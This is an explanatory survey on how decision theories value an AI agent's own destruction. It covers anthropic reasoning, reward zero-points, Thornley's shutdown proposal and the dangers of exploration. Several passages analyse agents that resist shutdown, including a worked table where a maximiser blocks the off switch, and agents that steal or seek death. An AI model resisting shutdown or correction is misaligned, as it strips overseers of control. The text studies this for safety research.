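The second step also requires the destruction to be instantaneous. If the server takes even a second to burn out, both branches contain a running program for that second, and the program has no reason to be certain which branch it is in until a sensor reports the temperature. Turchin adds that slow deaths make survival in a damaged state more likely, which for a program might mean running for years with a corrupted memory.

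*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* sets slow deaths aside and considers *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys people before they can see it coming. Few things that destroy servers or people are so abrupt, so even if the argument works for vacuum decay, it supports few conclusions about ordinary dangers.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2019 that existence is evidence for a kind of immortality. Under certain assumptions, every finite arrangement of matter recurs endlessly in an infinite universe. If your recurrences aren't you, you live only once in an infinite stretch of time, and the probability that your one life would fall in this century is zero. Since you are alive now, Huemer concludes that your recurrences are you and that you live again and again.

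*Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* replies that "I exist now" is true whenever anyone says it, so it was certain to be true under both theories and supports neither. The prisoner who survived the firing squad has evidence of a plot only because they can also say that the marksmen fired. A prisoner who fainted before the shots and woke with amnesia could say only "I exist now", and would have no such evidence. By the same reasoning, the program can learn something from a log of 20 days of survival on one server, but not from its existence alone.

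### The costs of rejecting immortality

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that many supporters of the many-worlds interpretation have dismissed quantum immortality too easily. It is aimed at physicists and philosophers such as Sean Carroll, David Wallace and Papineau, who want a theory with as few basic ingredients as possible.

Papineau says that surviving the experiment would not be evidence for many worlds. The theory guarantees that someone survives, but the survivor learns "I am the one who survived", and many worlds doesn't make that any more likely. The paper objects that "I am the survivor" is trivially true on the view of identity that Carroll and others favour, where a person is a series of stages that can have several continuations. After an instant death in one branch, there is nobody else the survivor could have been. Papineau's argument works only if each person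 has a hidden identity that was tied to one branch all along. His argument would also rule out a popular explanation of why the laws of physics suit life, which is that there are many universes and we could only find ourselves in a suitable one.

The other part of the dispute is about which future branches an agent should care about. Opponents of quantum immortality say a rational agent should care about all its future branches in proportion to their weight. Supporters say that, as far as its own experiences are concerned, an agent need care only about branches in which it has living successors. The paper finds no fact about physics or identity that settles this, so opponents would need an extra axiom about what it is rational to value.

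In support of the second view, the paper describes a world that has depended on a new kind of fusion reactor for over twenty years. Physicists then discover that the reactors cause vacuum decay so often that everyone should expect to die within five minutes. The survivors panic, but nothing seems to happen, and over the following decades most people stop worrying and many come to believe in quantum immortality. The paper suggests that an attitude has something in its favour if people could live with it. However, the story reports only the survivors' views, a selection like David's choice of centenarians. The paper anticipates this objection and argues that the survivors can't be mistaken if there is no fact for them to be wrong about.

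The paper still accepts the Born rule for every objective question about what will happen, including whether a particular person survives, and those are the questions that matter most to a forecaster. The certainty in the paper is only about what an agent's successors will observe, given that the agent has some. In a market, this is like a bet on survival that is called off if the program perishes. That bet has a price of 1, but an ordinary ticket on "the device destroys the server" still costs 0.50.

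### Choosing a rule for all the copies

Another approach, Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, is to decide what all the copies should do instead of working out which copy one is. An updateless agent uses its starting probabilities to pick the best *policy*, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation. It then follows that plan instead of updating the probabilities and choosing again.

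For a forecaster without copies, this often leads to the same choices as ordinary updating. Take the single server that had even odds of being faulty and, if faulty, a 10% chance of failing each day. The program considers a policy of paying x on day 20 for a ticket that pays 1 if the server is faulty. The program reaches day 20 on a sound server with probability 0.5, and loses x. It reaches day 20 on a faulty server with probability 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.061, and gains 1 − x. The policy breaks even when x is 0.108, which matches the updated probability of 10.8% that the server is faulty.

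Armstrong describes *anthropic decision theory* as the version of updateless decision theory for cases with copies. It uses only the ordinary probabilities, what the agents want, and how their decisions are connected. Identical copies in identical situations make the same choice, so each can reason as if it were choosing for all of them. Non-identical agents can sometimes do the same by adopting a *self-confirming linking*, a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it.

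Suppose that on the morning after the coin toss, someone offers each running copy of the program a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If all the winnings go to the program's owner, a policy of buying loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails, because two copies buy. The expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so the copies should buy at any price below 0.67. The limit changes with who gets the money and what the copies care about:

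| What counts | Result after heads | Result after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winnings, paid to one owner | −x | 2(1 − x) | 0.67 |
| One ticket for the owner, however many copies order it | −x | 1 − x | 0.50 |
| The average winnings of the running copies | −x | 1 − x | 0.50 |
| Only the winnings of the copy on A | −x | 1 − x | 0.50 |
| Only the winnings of the copy on B | 0 | 1 − x | 1.00 |

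In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a coin determines whether a woman wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of the first waking. Armstrong derives betting limits of two-thirds and one half for this puzzle. Agents that add up everyone's winnings bet as if they followed the self-indication assumption (SIA), and agents that average them bet as if they followed the self-sampling assumption (SSA). A selfish agent can do either, depending on what it counts as itself. Its limit is two-thirds if it values only its own body, and one half if it also values whichever identical copy exists after heads.

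The highest price a copy will pay for a ticket also doesn't show how likely it thinks tails is. Suppose the winnings go to the owner, and a copy thinks heads and tails are equally likely but treats its choice as evidence that any other copy will choose the same. If it buys, it expects two tickets to pay out after tails, so it will pay up to 0.67. A copy that gives tails a probability of two-thirds, but counts only the ticket it buys itself, has the same limit.

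Armstrong applies this to the Doomsday Argument. Suppose an agent cares about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. It gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving a danger, and ten times as many people will ever live if humanity survives. An extra dollar then adds a tenth as much to the average if humanity survives. By the price formula for bettors who value money differently in different outcomes, with m = 0.1, the agent would pay only about 9% of the payout for a ticket on survival, which would make it look pessimistic even though it still gives survival a 50% chance.

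It is less clear how an updateless agent should use an internal market. The agent needs starting probabilities, but a market's early prices can be almost arbitrary, and its later prices are better because they reflect new information. If the agent commits to a policy on the first day, it may be bound to a policy based on bad prices. If it waits, it has to choose which day's prices to use as its starting probabilities.

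### Are self-locating beliefs just preferences?

Adlam argues that reason doesn't constrain pure self-locating beliefs, except perhaps by requiring them to obey the rules of probability. We give each side of a die an equal chance because of how dice are made and thrown, and we would change our minds if we learned that the die was weighted. But no process places "me" in one copy rather than another, so equal probabilities have no comparable basis here.

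In one of Adlam's examples, scientists put someone to sleep, make five copies and destroy the original. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to its number, so the copies wake with very different masses. Before learning its mass, each copy must bet on its own number, and all of them will choose the same one. If they value everyone's winnings equally, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they value winnings in proportion to the winner's mass, they should bet on 10. Once they have decided how much each copy's winnings matter, no further evidence could show that their probabilities were wrong. Adlam concludes that the probabilities in such bets only reflect how much the copies care about each other, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves had called a *caring measure*.

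If the copies on servers A and B give weight w to the winnings of the copy on A and 1 − w to those of the copy on B, they should pay up to 1/(1 + w) for the ticket on tails. This is 0.67 when both count equally, and it ranges from 0.50 to 1 depending on w. A copy could describe w as the probability that it is on A, but it would make the same bets if w were only a preference. If Adlam is right, there is also no correct price for "I stop tonight" until the copy reads its serial number.

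One reply is that equal probabilities are the only fair response when nothing favours one copy over another. Adlam answers that a case where the reasons balance, as with a fair die, is different from one where no reason could ever exist.

Very large universes raise a more serious worry. Neal points out that in a large enough universe, some observer somewhere will get a misleading result from almost any experiment. To learn from our own experiments, we seem to need to assume that we are probably not among those observers. If that assumption is unjustified, it is hard to see how we could test a theory on which the universe is that large. Adlam accepts that the argument may undermine some scientific reasoning about such theories.

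### "What will I observe next?"

The physicist Markus Müller takes almost the opposite view. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he assumes that "what will I observe next?" always has an objective answer, even for someone who is about to be copied, and tries to explain the physical world on that basis. He treats an observer at a given moment as a *self state*, a pattern of information. The probability of each possible next state is whatever an ideal method of induction would assign it given only the current state. In the simplest version, the *bit model*, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s that grows one digit at a time, with probabilities based on Solomonoff's universal predictor.

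On this view, neither copy of the program can sensibly ask whether it is on A or B. It is a pattern that both servers happen to contain, and the number of servers makes no difference to what it should expect. Müller applies the same idea to *Boltzmann brains*, which random movements of particles might assemble by chance, complete with false memories. Some theories of the universe imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains. Müller says you should still expect your next experience to be an ordinary one, because that is what induction predicts from your memories. (Adlam suggests a different reason to bet that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, which is that such a brain wouldn't last long enough to enjoy its winnings.)

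Müller's theory also implies that if someone shuts down a simulated world that receives nothing from outside, its inhabitants don't die. Their self states still exist as mathematical patterns, and induction still predicts that their world will continue. Müller suggests that human death might be less like permanent unconsciousness than like "falling out of the universe", perhaps followed by finding oneself in another. The theory doesn't yet make a definite claim about human death, because an observer in the bit model never forgets anything. Müller is still working on a version that allows memories to disappear.

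The theory assumes that every self state has a successor, so it can't count as independent evidence that observers never end. The bit model also rescales the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the shortfall that could have represented the chance of death.

Müller argues that we can trust the theory about private matters like death if its predictions about public matters are correct. In the bit model, an observer's expectations eventually match any process that a computer could simulate, possibly including ordinary physics. But a theory on which death is the end makes the same public predictions, so the success of those predictions can't show which theory is right about death. Müller says that an observer could test the theory privately by dying, but might forget what the test was about.

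## The value a decision theory gives to the agent's own end

An agent can't decide what to do about its possible destruction from the probability alone. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so it needs a value for every outcome, including those in which it no longer exists. If the program on the server assigns a 5% chance to burning out today, it still needs a value for how much worse that would be than a day of bad forecasts.

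AIXI values a history by adding up the rewards in its percepts, usually with a *discount* that makes later rewards count for less. If it receives one reward a day, a history that ends after 20 days contains 20 rewards but none for the end itself, because no further percept arrives to carry one.

### The zero hidden in the sum

The standard formula for expected value passes over this gap without any sign of trouble. It is

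V = Σ γₜ × rₜ × ν(h),

where the sum covers every finite history h, t is the number of steps in h, rₜ is its last reward, γₜ is the discount for step t, and ν(h) is the probability that events begin with h. Death cuts off all the longer histories, so nothing more enters the sum. But a dead agent that somehow went on receiving a reward of 0 every day would add nothing to the sum either. Anyone who uses the formula has therefore valued being dead at 0, whether or not they meant to.

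Suppose the program has one job left and can do it carefully or fast. The careful method earns a reward of 0.80 and is safe. The fast method earns 0.85, but it has a 10% chance of overheating the server and destroying the program before the reward arrives. The table compares the two methods on three scales.

| Scale | Careful | Fast | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as given | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 | careful |
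| 1 subtracted from every reward | −0.20 | 0.9 × (−0.15) = −0.135 | fast |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, and death set at −1 | −0.20 | −0.135 − 0.10 = −0.235 | careful |

The zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 1 from every reward should not change how the options rank. If every option is certain to deliver a reward, the ranking stays the same because each option's value falls by exactly 1. But the fast method delivers a reward only 90% of the time, so its value falls by only 0.9. The third row also subtracts 1 from the value of death, which restores the careful method's original lead of 0.035.

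Over a longer life, adding a constant c to every reward raises the expected value by c times the number of rewards the agent expects to receive before it is destroyed, with later ones discounted. A positive c therefore rewards survival, and a negative c penalizes it. An engineer who wants the program to hurry might deduct a little for each step it takes, without noticing that this also makes destruction more attractive. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is still harmless, because the value of destruction stays at 0.

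### Agents that avoid death and agents that seek it

Martin and colleagues proved that missing probability has the same effect as a permanent state with reward 0. They also worked out the consequences for an agent that knows its environment exactly. Such an agent has no false beliefs about danger, so its behaviour depends only on its rewards.

An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent never takes the fatal action. If every reward is negative, every action that lets the agent live is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. AIXI's rewards usually range from 0 to 1, so no outcome is worse than death, whereas a range from −1 to 0 would make death at least as good as any other outcome.

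These theorems leave out cases where rewards are negative on some days and positive on others. In those cases, a change in patience alone can determine whether an agent avoids death or prefers it. Suppose the program would receive −1 today and 0.5 on every later day. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, living is worth −1 + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5, and the program avoids death. If each day counts for half as much, living is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the program prefers to die.

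Martin and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the reward range as a safety device. Other proposals for automatic shutdown need someone to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, since it would want to destroy itself and would do so once it became competent enough. Martin and colleagues admit that an agent looking for a way to die is also a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way would be a serious design challenge. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that such an agent may be fairly safe but isn't very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

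### Giving an ended history its own value

The agent's end gets a value of zero because of the way rewards are added up, and a designer can choose a different value. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI whose utility function covers finite histories as well as infinite ones. If a finite history is interpreted as the agent's death, it is an outcome with a probability like any other.

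The designer might value an ended history at the sum of its rewards, which again counts the time after the end as zero, or might also subtract a penalty for dying. Adding the same constant to the utility of every history, ended or not, again leaves the agent's choices unchanged, because the probabilities of all the histories sum to one.

But some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing. A bonus for dying can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives a small positive reward each day and can end its life whenever it likes for a bonus of 10. Waiting one more day always increases its total reward, but if it waits forever, it never gets the bonus.

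Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring utility to be *continuous*, which here means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Any bonus or penalty for dying must therefore shrink towards 0 the later death comes, so a fixed penalty of 10 for dying, however late, breaks the rule. (They don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition.) Within that limit, the designer can choose any number, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another.

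### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

All this assumes that missing probability is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter also work out the consequences of their alternative, which treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

Suppose the agent's probabilities for the next percept add up to 0.95. On this reading, the other 0.05 belongs to some continuation, but the agent has no idea which. Its beliefs are therefore a set of probability distributions, which theorists of *imprecise probability* call a *credal set*. Each distribution assigns the missing 0.05 differently. A cautious agent works out each policy's expected value under every distribution in the set and picks the policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

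The *Choquet integral* gives that lowest value directly. If utility u is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards.

For each level b, the formula counts the probability that is certain to fall on histories worth at least b. The missing probability at a broken-off history counts only if every possible continuation of that history is worth at least b. The result equals an ordinary expected value in which each broken-off history has the value of its worst continuation.

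Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous environment" shows how much can depend on the reading. At each step the agent chooses between action 1, which safely gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the agent's percepts before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are multiplied by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 on either reading.

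On the death reading, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, which is less than the safe policy is worth. The first payment arrives with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, which gives 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

On the ignorance reading, the rewards in this environment are always 1 or 2, so the worst that can follow a silence is a reward of 1 at every later step. The table gives both values for the risky policy.

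| Payments before the silence | Probability | Value if the silence is death | Value with the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| t | 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ | 2 − 2/2ᵗ | 2 − 1/2ᵗ |
| Expected value | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The risky policy is now worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the alternative, so the ranking reverses. Wyeth and Hutter state only that the value is above 2/3, and the 4/3 figure is an inference from their result about worst continuations.

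On the ignorance reading, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is better, because the value of the worst continuation falls too. The ranking can change on the death reading, where subtracting more than 0.5 from both rewards makes the risky policy the better one, as it already is on the ignorance reading.

The ignorance reading also depends on the list of possible rewards. If the designer adds 0 to the list, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever and the risky policy is worth 2/3 again, even though the perilous environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when the list includes 0 and no negative rewards.

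They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An optimist could assume the best continuation and value the risky policy at 2, as could an agent that used Solomonoff's method of ignoring the programs that fall silent and rescaling the rest. The pessimistic rule has a technical advantage, since a computer can approximate the values from below by running programs for longer and longer. This isn't generally possible on the death reading if rewards can be negative, but that doesn't make the ignorance reading true. If the silence is in fact death, an agent that expects at least 1 a step afterwards will choose the risky policy and collect one payment, on average, before it dies.

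### Caring about the world instead of the percepts

Under both readings, a history's value depends only on what the agent receives. Most people also care about things they will never observe, which is why they write wills. An agent could likewise have a utility function over states of the world, and the world usually continues after the agent is gone.

Suppose the program issues flood warnings for a town, and one evening it can send a warning only by overloading and destroying its server. The warning would save 30 people. If the program values only its own positive rewards, it stays silent. If it values lives, it also has to count the people it could no longer save. Suppose it would save 40 more people in the coming years, but a replacement would save 35 of them. Its end would then lead to five deaths, so it should send the warning. With no replacement, its end would lead to 40 deaths, so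 it should stay silent. On this view, the value of the agent's end is the difference in value between the world without the agent and the world with it, which the agent can estimate in the same way as the effects of any other loss.

Such an agent could also have a reason to accept being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm. Suppose the program values another year of its work at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and puts the chance that it will cause one at 0.1%. Continuing is worth about 9. If a request from the engineers raises that chance to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, and shutting down, at 0, is better. The request has this effect only if the agent cares about roughly the right things and trusts the engineers' judgement. An agent that valued only the number of forecasts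 in the world might learn from the request only that someone was about to interfere.

The main objection to this approach is that a utility function over states of the world refers to things such as people or servers, and the agent may later adopt a theory of physics that contains only fields or particles. It would then have to work out what its goals refer to, a problem known as an *ontological crisis*. An agent that maximizes reward doesn't have this problem because it receives its rewards as numbers.

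### Counting the computations that the universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel try to define utility so that it still applies when the agent's theory of physics changes. Their agents care about which computations the universe runs, such as the agent's own program deciding what to do after it sees a flooded street. Theories that differ about what the world is made of can each be used to determine whether the universe runs that program. The agent treats its own hardware as part of the universe, and its death means that the universe stops running certain computations.

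"Infra-Bayesian" refers to the cautious rule from the ignorance reading, in which the agent holds a set of distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. The original theory also included a *monotonicity condition* on utility, under which a universe that runs more computations can never be worse than one that runs fewer.

Kosoy explained the condition with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. There are four possibilities:

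- the universe runs neither experience, which must be the worst case;
- it runs only the red one;
- it runs only the green one;
- it runs both, which must be the best case.

Under monotonicity, the agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but it may not prefer nothing to red or green. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse for it. For any agent that obeys monotonicity, the worst outcome is the destruction of the whole universe. By contrast, an agent that sums rewards values death at 0 and can value other outcomes above or below it.

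The condition comes from the mathematics, not from a view about the value of life. Kosoy and Appel use a rule called the *bridge transform* to work out which computations a physical universe runs. The original rule always leaves open the possibility that the universe runs more computations than the physics seems to require, up to every computation there is. A cautious agent plans for the worst possibility left open. If extra computations could be bad, the worst case would seemingly be a universe that runs all the bad ones, and the agent's choices would make no difference to it.

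A reader of the post objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know," and listed possible ways out. In a later review, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange.

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a revised bridge transform, also devised by Kosoy, that removes the condition. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than it has to. The agent can then believe that a certain program isn't running and count that as good. Under the old theory, a selfish agent with copies could care only about its best-off copy, so the loss of server B would not matter to it as long as the copy on A was doing at least as well. The new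 version allows many other ways of combining the copies' welfare.

Under the revised rule, ruling out some possibilities about physics and computation sometimes adds new possibilities about which programs run, which it should never do. In Ogren's example, an agent that starts with no idea how computations relate to physics becomes sure that they are unconnected. The theory also lacks proofs that its agents learn well, and Ogren notes that formal guarantees would have to assume an uncorrupted memory, which a failing server may not provide. Without monotonicity, the theory no longer settles the value of death, which can be the worst outcome or better than some others, depending on the utility function the agent is given.

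### Refusing to compare lives of different lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that some agents should not rank longer and shorter lives against each other. The proposal addresses the *shutdown problem*, the difficulty of building agents that pursue goals competently but let people switch them off. Thorstad recounts Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to stop anyone pressing its off switch if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the switch itself if it prefers what it expects from being off. An agent exactly indifferent between the two would leave the switch alone, but the slightest improvement to either option would end its indifference.

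Thornley therefore drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A *trajectory* is a whole life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), the agent can prefer one ten-day life to another, but has no preference between a ten-day life and an eleven-day one. Thornley defines a lack of preference by the agent's behaviour, as choosing between the options at random. Improving one of two tied options would make the agent prefer it, but under POST no improvement creates a preference between lives of different lengths. The program might have no preference between a short life with 10 forecasts and a long one with 5, and still have none if the short life had 1,000.

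Real choices usually change the probabilities of different lifespans rather than guaranteeing a particular one. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, much as someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get in a draw won't pay the shop to change the odds. With some further assumptions, the agent maximises expected utility as if its actions couldn't affect how long it lives.

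Suppose the engineer plans to switch the program off tonight. The program can allow this, or spend part of today blocking the switch.

| | Total forecasts if it stops tonight | Total forecasts if it runs until tomorrow night | Chance of running tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Resist | 8 | 18 | 90% |

An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 forecasts if it allows the shutdown and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 18 = 17 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's agent ignores how its choice changes the chance of a longer life. Allowing the shutdown gives two more forecasts at either length (10 rather than 8, or 20 rather than 18), so the agent allows it. It may know that resisting would probably work, but it doesn't count a longer life as a gain.

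Thorstad objects that a bad argument for tax evasion works the same way. Whether or not you are going to be jailed, you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thorstad's main example comes from agents that Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained in 2026 to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button lengthens the game. The training rewards agents for varying the game's length and for *usefulness*, measured as the share of the available coins they collect in a game of that length. The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both. But in a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, an agent can be perfectly "useful" while passing up the longer game half the time. It would pass it up just as often if the longer game offered 1,000 coins and the shorter one offered one. Thorstad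 calls such losses a high "safety tax", since longer lives often let an agent do more good. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to agents that don't know how long they will run, because they can still plan ahead. Suppose the program could produce 10 forecasts today and 10 tomorrow, or spend today on an upgrade and produce 40 tomorrow. If it gives equal weight to being switched off tonight and being switched off tomorrow night, the upgrade scores 40 (0 + 40) and the ordinary routine scores 30 (10 + 20), so it chooses the upgrade. It still won't give up anything to raise its chance of running tomorrow.

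An agent that ignores its chance of being shut down can act recklessly. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Honest work yields about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then switch the agent off and retrain it to dislike stealing, because it won't resist.

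That reply covers shutdown by people who keep the agent's code, but not a fire. Suppose the program could give up one forecast to have a failing cooling pump repaired, which would cut the risk of burning out from 10% to 1%. If burning out counts as the end of a trajectory, the repair leaves the program one forecast worse off at every trajectory length, so it never chooses the repair. Thornley maintains that these agents can take care to avoid accidents that aren't shutdowns. For a burnt-out server, this seems to require that the trajectory continue after the fire, with a value assigned to each empty day. That value is 0 if an empty day counts as a day with no forecasts.

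## Choosing when a fatal option cannot be tried

An agent that has assigned a probability and a value to its own end must still estimate how each option would change that probability. If an option might be fatal and the agent has never tried it, the agent cannot base that estimate on its own experience.

Suppose the program on the server can choose between two cooling settings. The usual setting lets it make 5 forecasts a day, and a new setting either lets it make 6 or burns out the server at once. The program can choose using *conditional prices* from its internal market. If a ticket on "the program uses the new setting today" costs 0.20, and a ticket on "the program uses the new setting today and the server burns out" costs 0.06, then the probability of burning out, given the new setting, is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. If a burnt-out server counts as making 0 forecasts, the expected number of forecasts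 today under the new setting is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. This is less than 5, so the program keeps the usual setting.

When the agent doesn't use the new setting, the market cancels every bet that was conditional on it. A trader who put the risk at 99% and one who put it at 0.1% both get their money back, so the price can stay at 30% forever whether the setting is harmless or deadly.

Trying the setting would correct the price in only one direction, because the market can settle bets on it only if the server survives.

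### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can get stuck in the same way even when nothing is dangerous and the right choice is obvious. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent may take the $5 forever if it uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will get from each choice and then takes the option with the higher estimate.

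In the argument, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. Every day this trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and less if it takes the $10. No other trader can afford to move these prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and the market calls off the bets about the $10 because the agent didn't take it. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bets again the next day.

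Suppose the rich trader has a wealth of 1,000 and is certain that the $10 will pay nothing, while its only rival has a wealth of 1 and is certain that it will pay in full. If they bet in proportion to their wealth, like the pair who bet on the slow program's output, the market gives the $10 a 0.1% chance of paying. That probability stays the same unless someone makes the agent take the $10. Each such trial would roughly double the rival's wealth. After 11 trials the probability would be 61%, and the agent would start taking the $10 by itself.

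A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether it would be enough to subsidise traders who bet that every option has some chance of being taken. The reply was that a trader whose bets are conditional on an action loses money only if the agent takes that action, so it isn't enough for the market to expect that the agent might take it.

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed telling the traders which action the agent is considering and asking for separate predictions for each one. But the market can still score only the predictions for the action the agent took, and Benson-Tilsen thought the problem would probably remain.

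### The cost of forced exploration

The usual fix is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each option at random. This works in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days. But Garrabrant points out that a small chance of a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

If exploration leads the agent to take a certainly fatal option with probability e at each step, its chance of surviving n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ.

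| Chance of the fatal option per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Making exploration rarer over time doesn't solve the problem. If e is 1/(n + 1) on step n, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which still goes to 0 as n grows. If e shrinks as fast as the fading hazard in the AIXI example (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the agent has an even chance of living forever. But the same schedule also applies to harmless options, so the agent has an even chance of never trying a harmless one and never learning that it is harmless.

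Exploration can also mislead an agent that survives it. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee a random choice. Whenever the agent explores, taking the $10 earns more than taking the $5, so the agent learns to take the $10 and misses the larger reward. Random trials of a cooling setting could mislead the program too, because they would fall mostly on ordinary days, while a program that chose the setting deliberately might use it on the hottest ones.

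Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the agent can explore without losing anything. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10 after seeing a coin toss that is hidden from a powerful predictor. If the coin lands heads, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 on tails. The best plan is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, which earns $57.50 on average if the reward is $100. But an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by taking the $5, so it takes the $10. The predictor foresees this, and the agent averages only $10. If the reward were survival instead of money, the agent would have an even chance of being destroyed because it would not accept $5 less on tails.

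An updateless agent would pick the better plan before seeing the coin, but Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to combine this approach with logical induction.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

More sophisticated exploration methods have the same problem if they come with a strong enough guarantee. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment with computable probabilities, such an agent's expected future reward approaches, with probability 1, the best it could get from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, because no policy would do better from inside the trap.

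*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a mathematical design for such an agent, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the standard if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, is that the agent's expected future reward never approaches 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent gets no more recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability.

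If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*. A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it became unable to destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it stopped trying some plan after the hundredth attempt. There is another computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 101st attempt leads to maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would never get that reward, which would violate its guarantee. It therefore has to try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its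 chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already expects nearly the maximum reward forever has nothing to gain from further attempts. But the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review would try everything even with that expectation.

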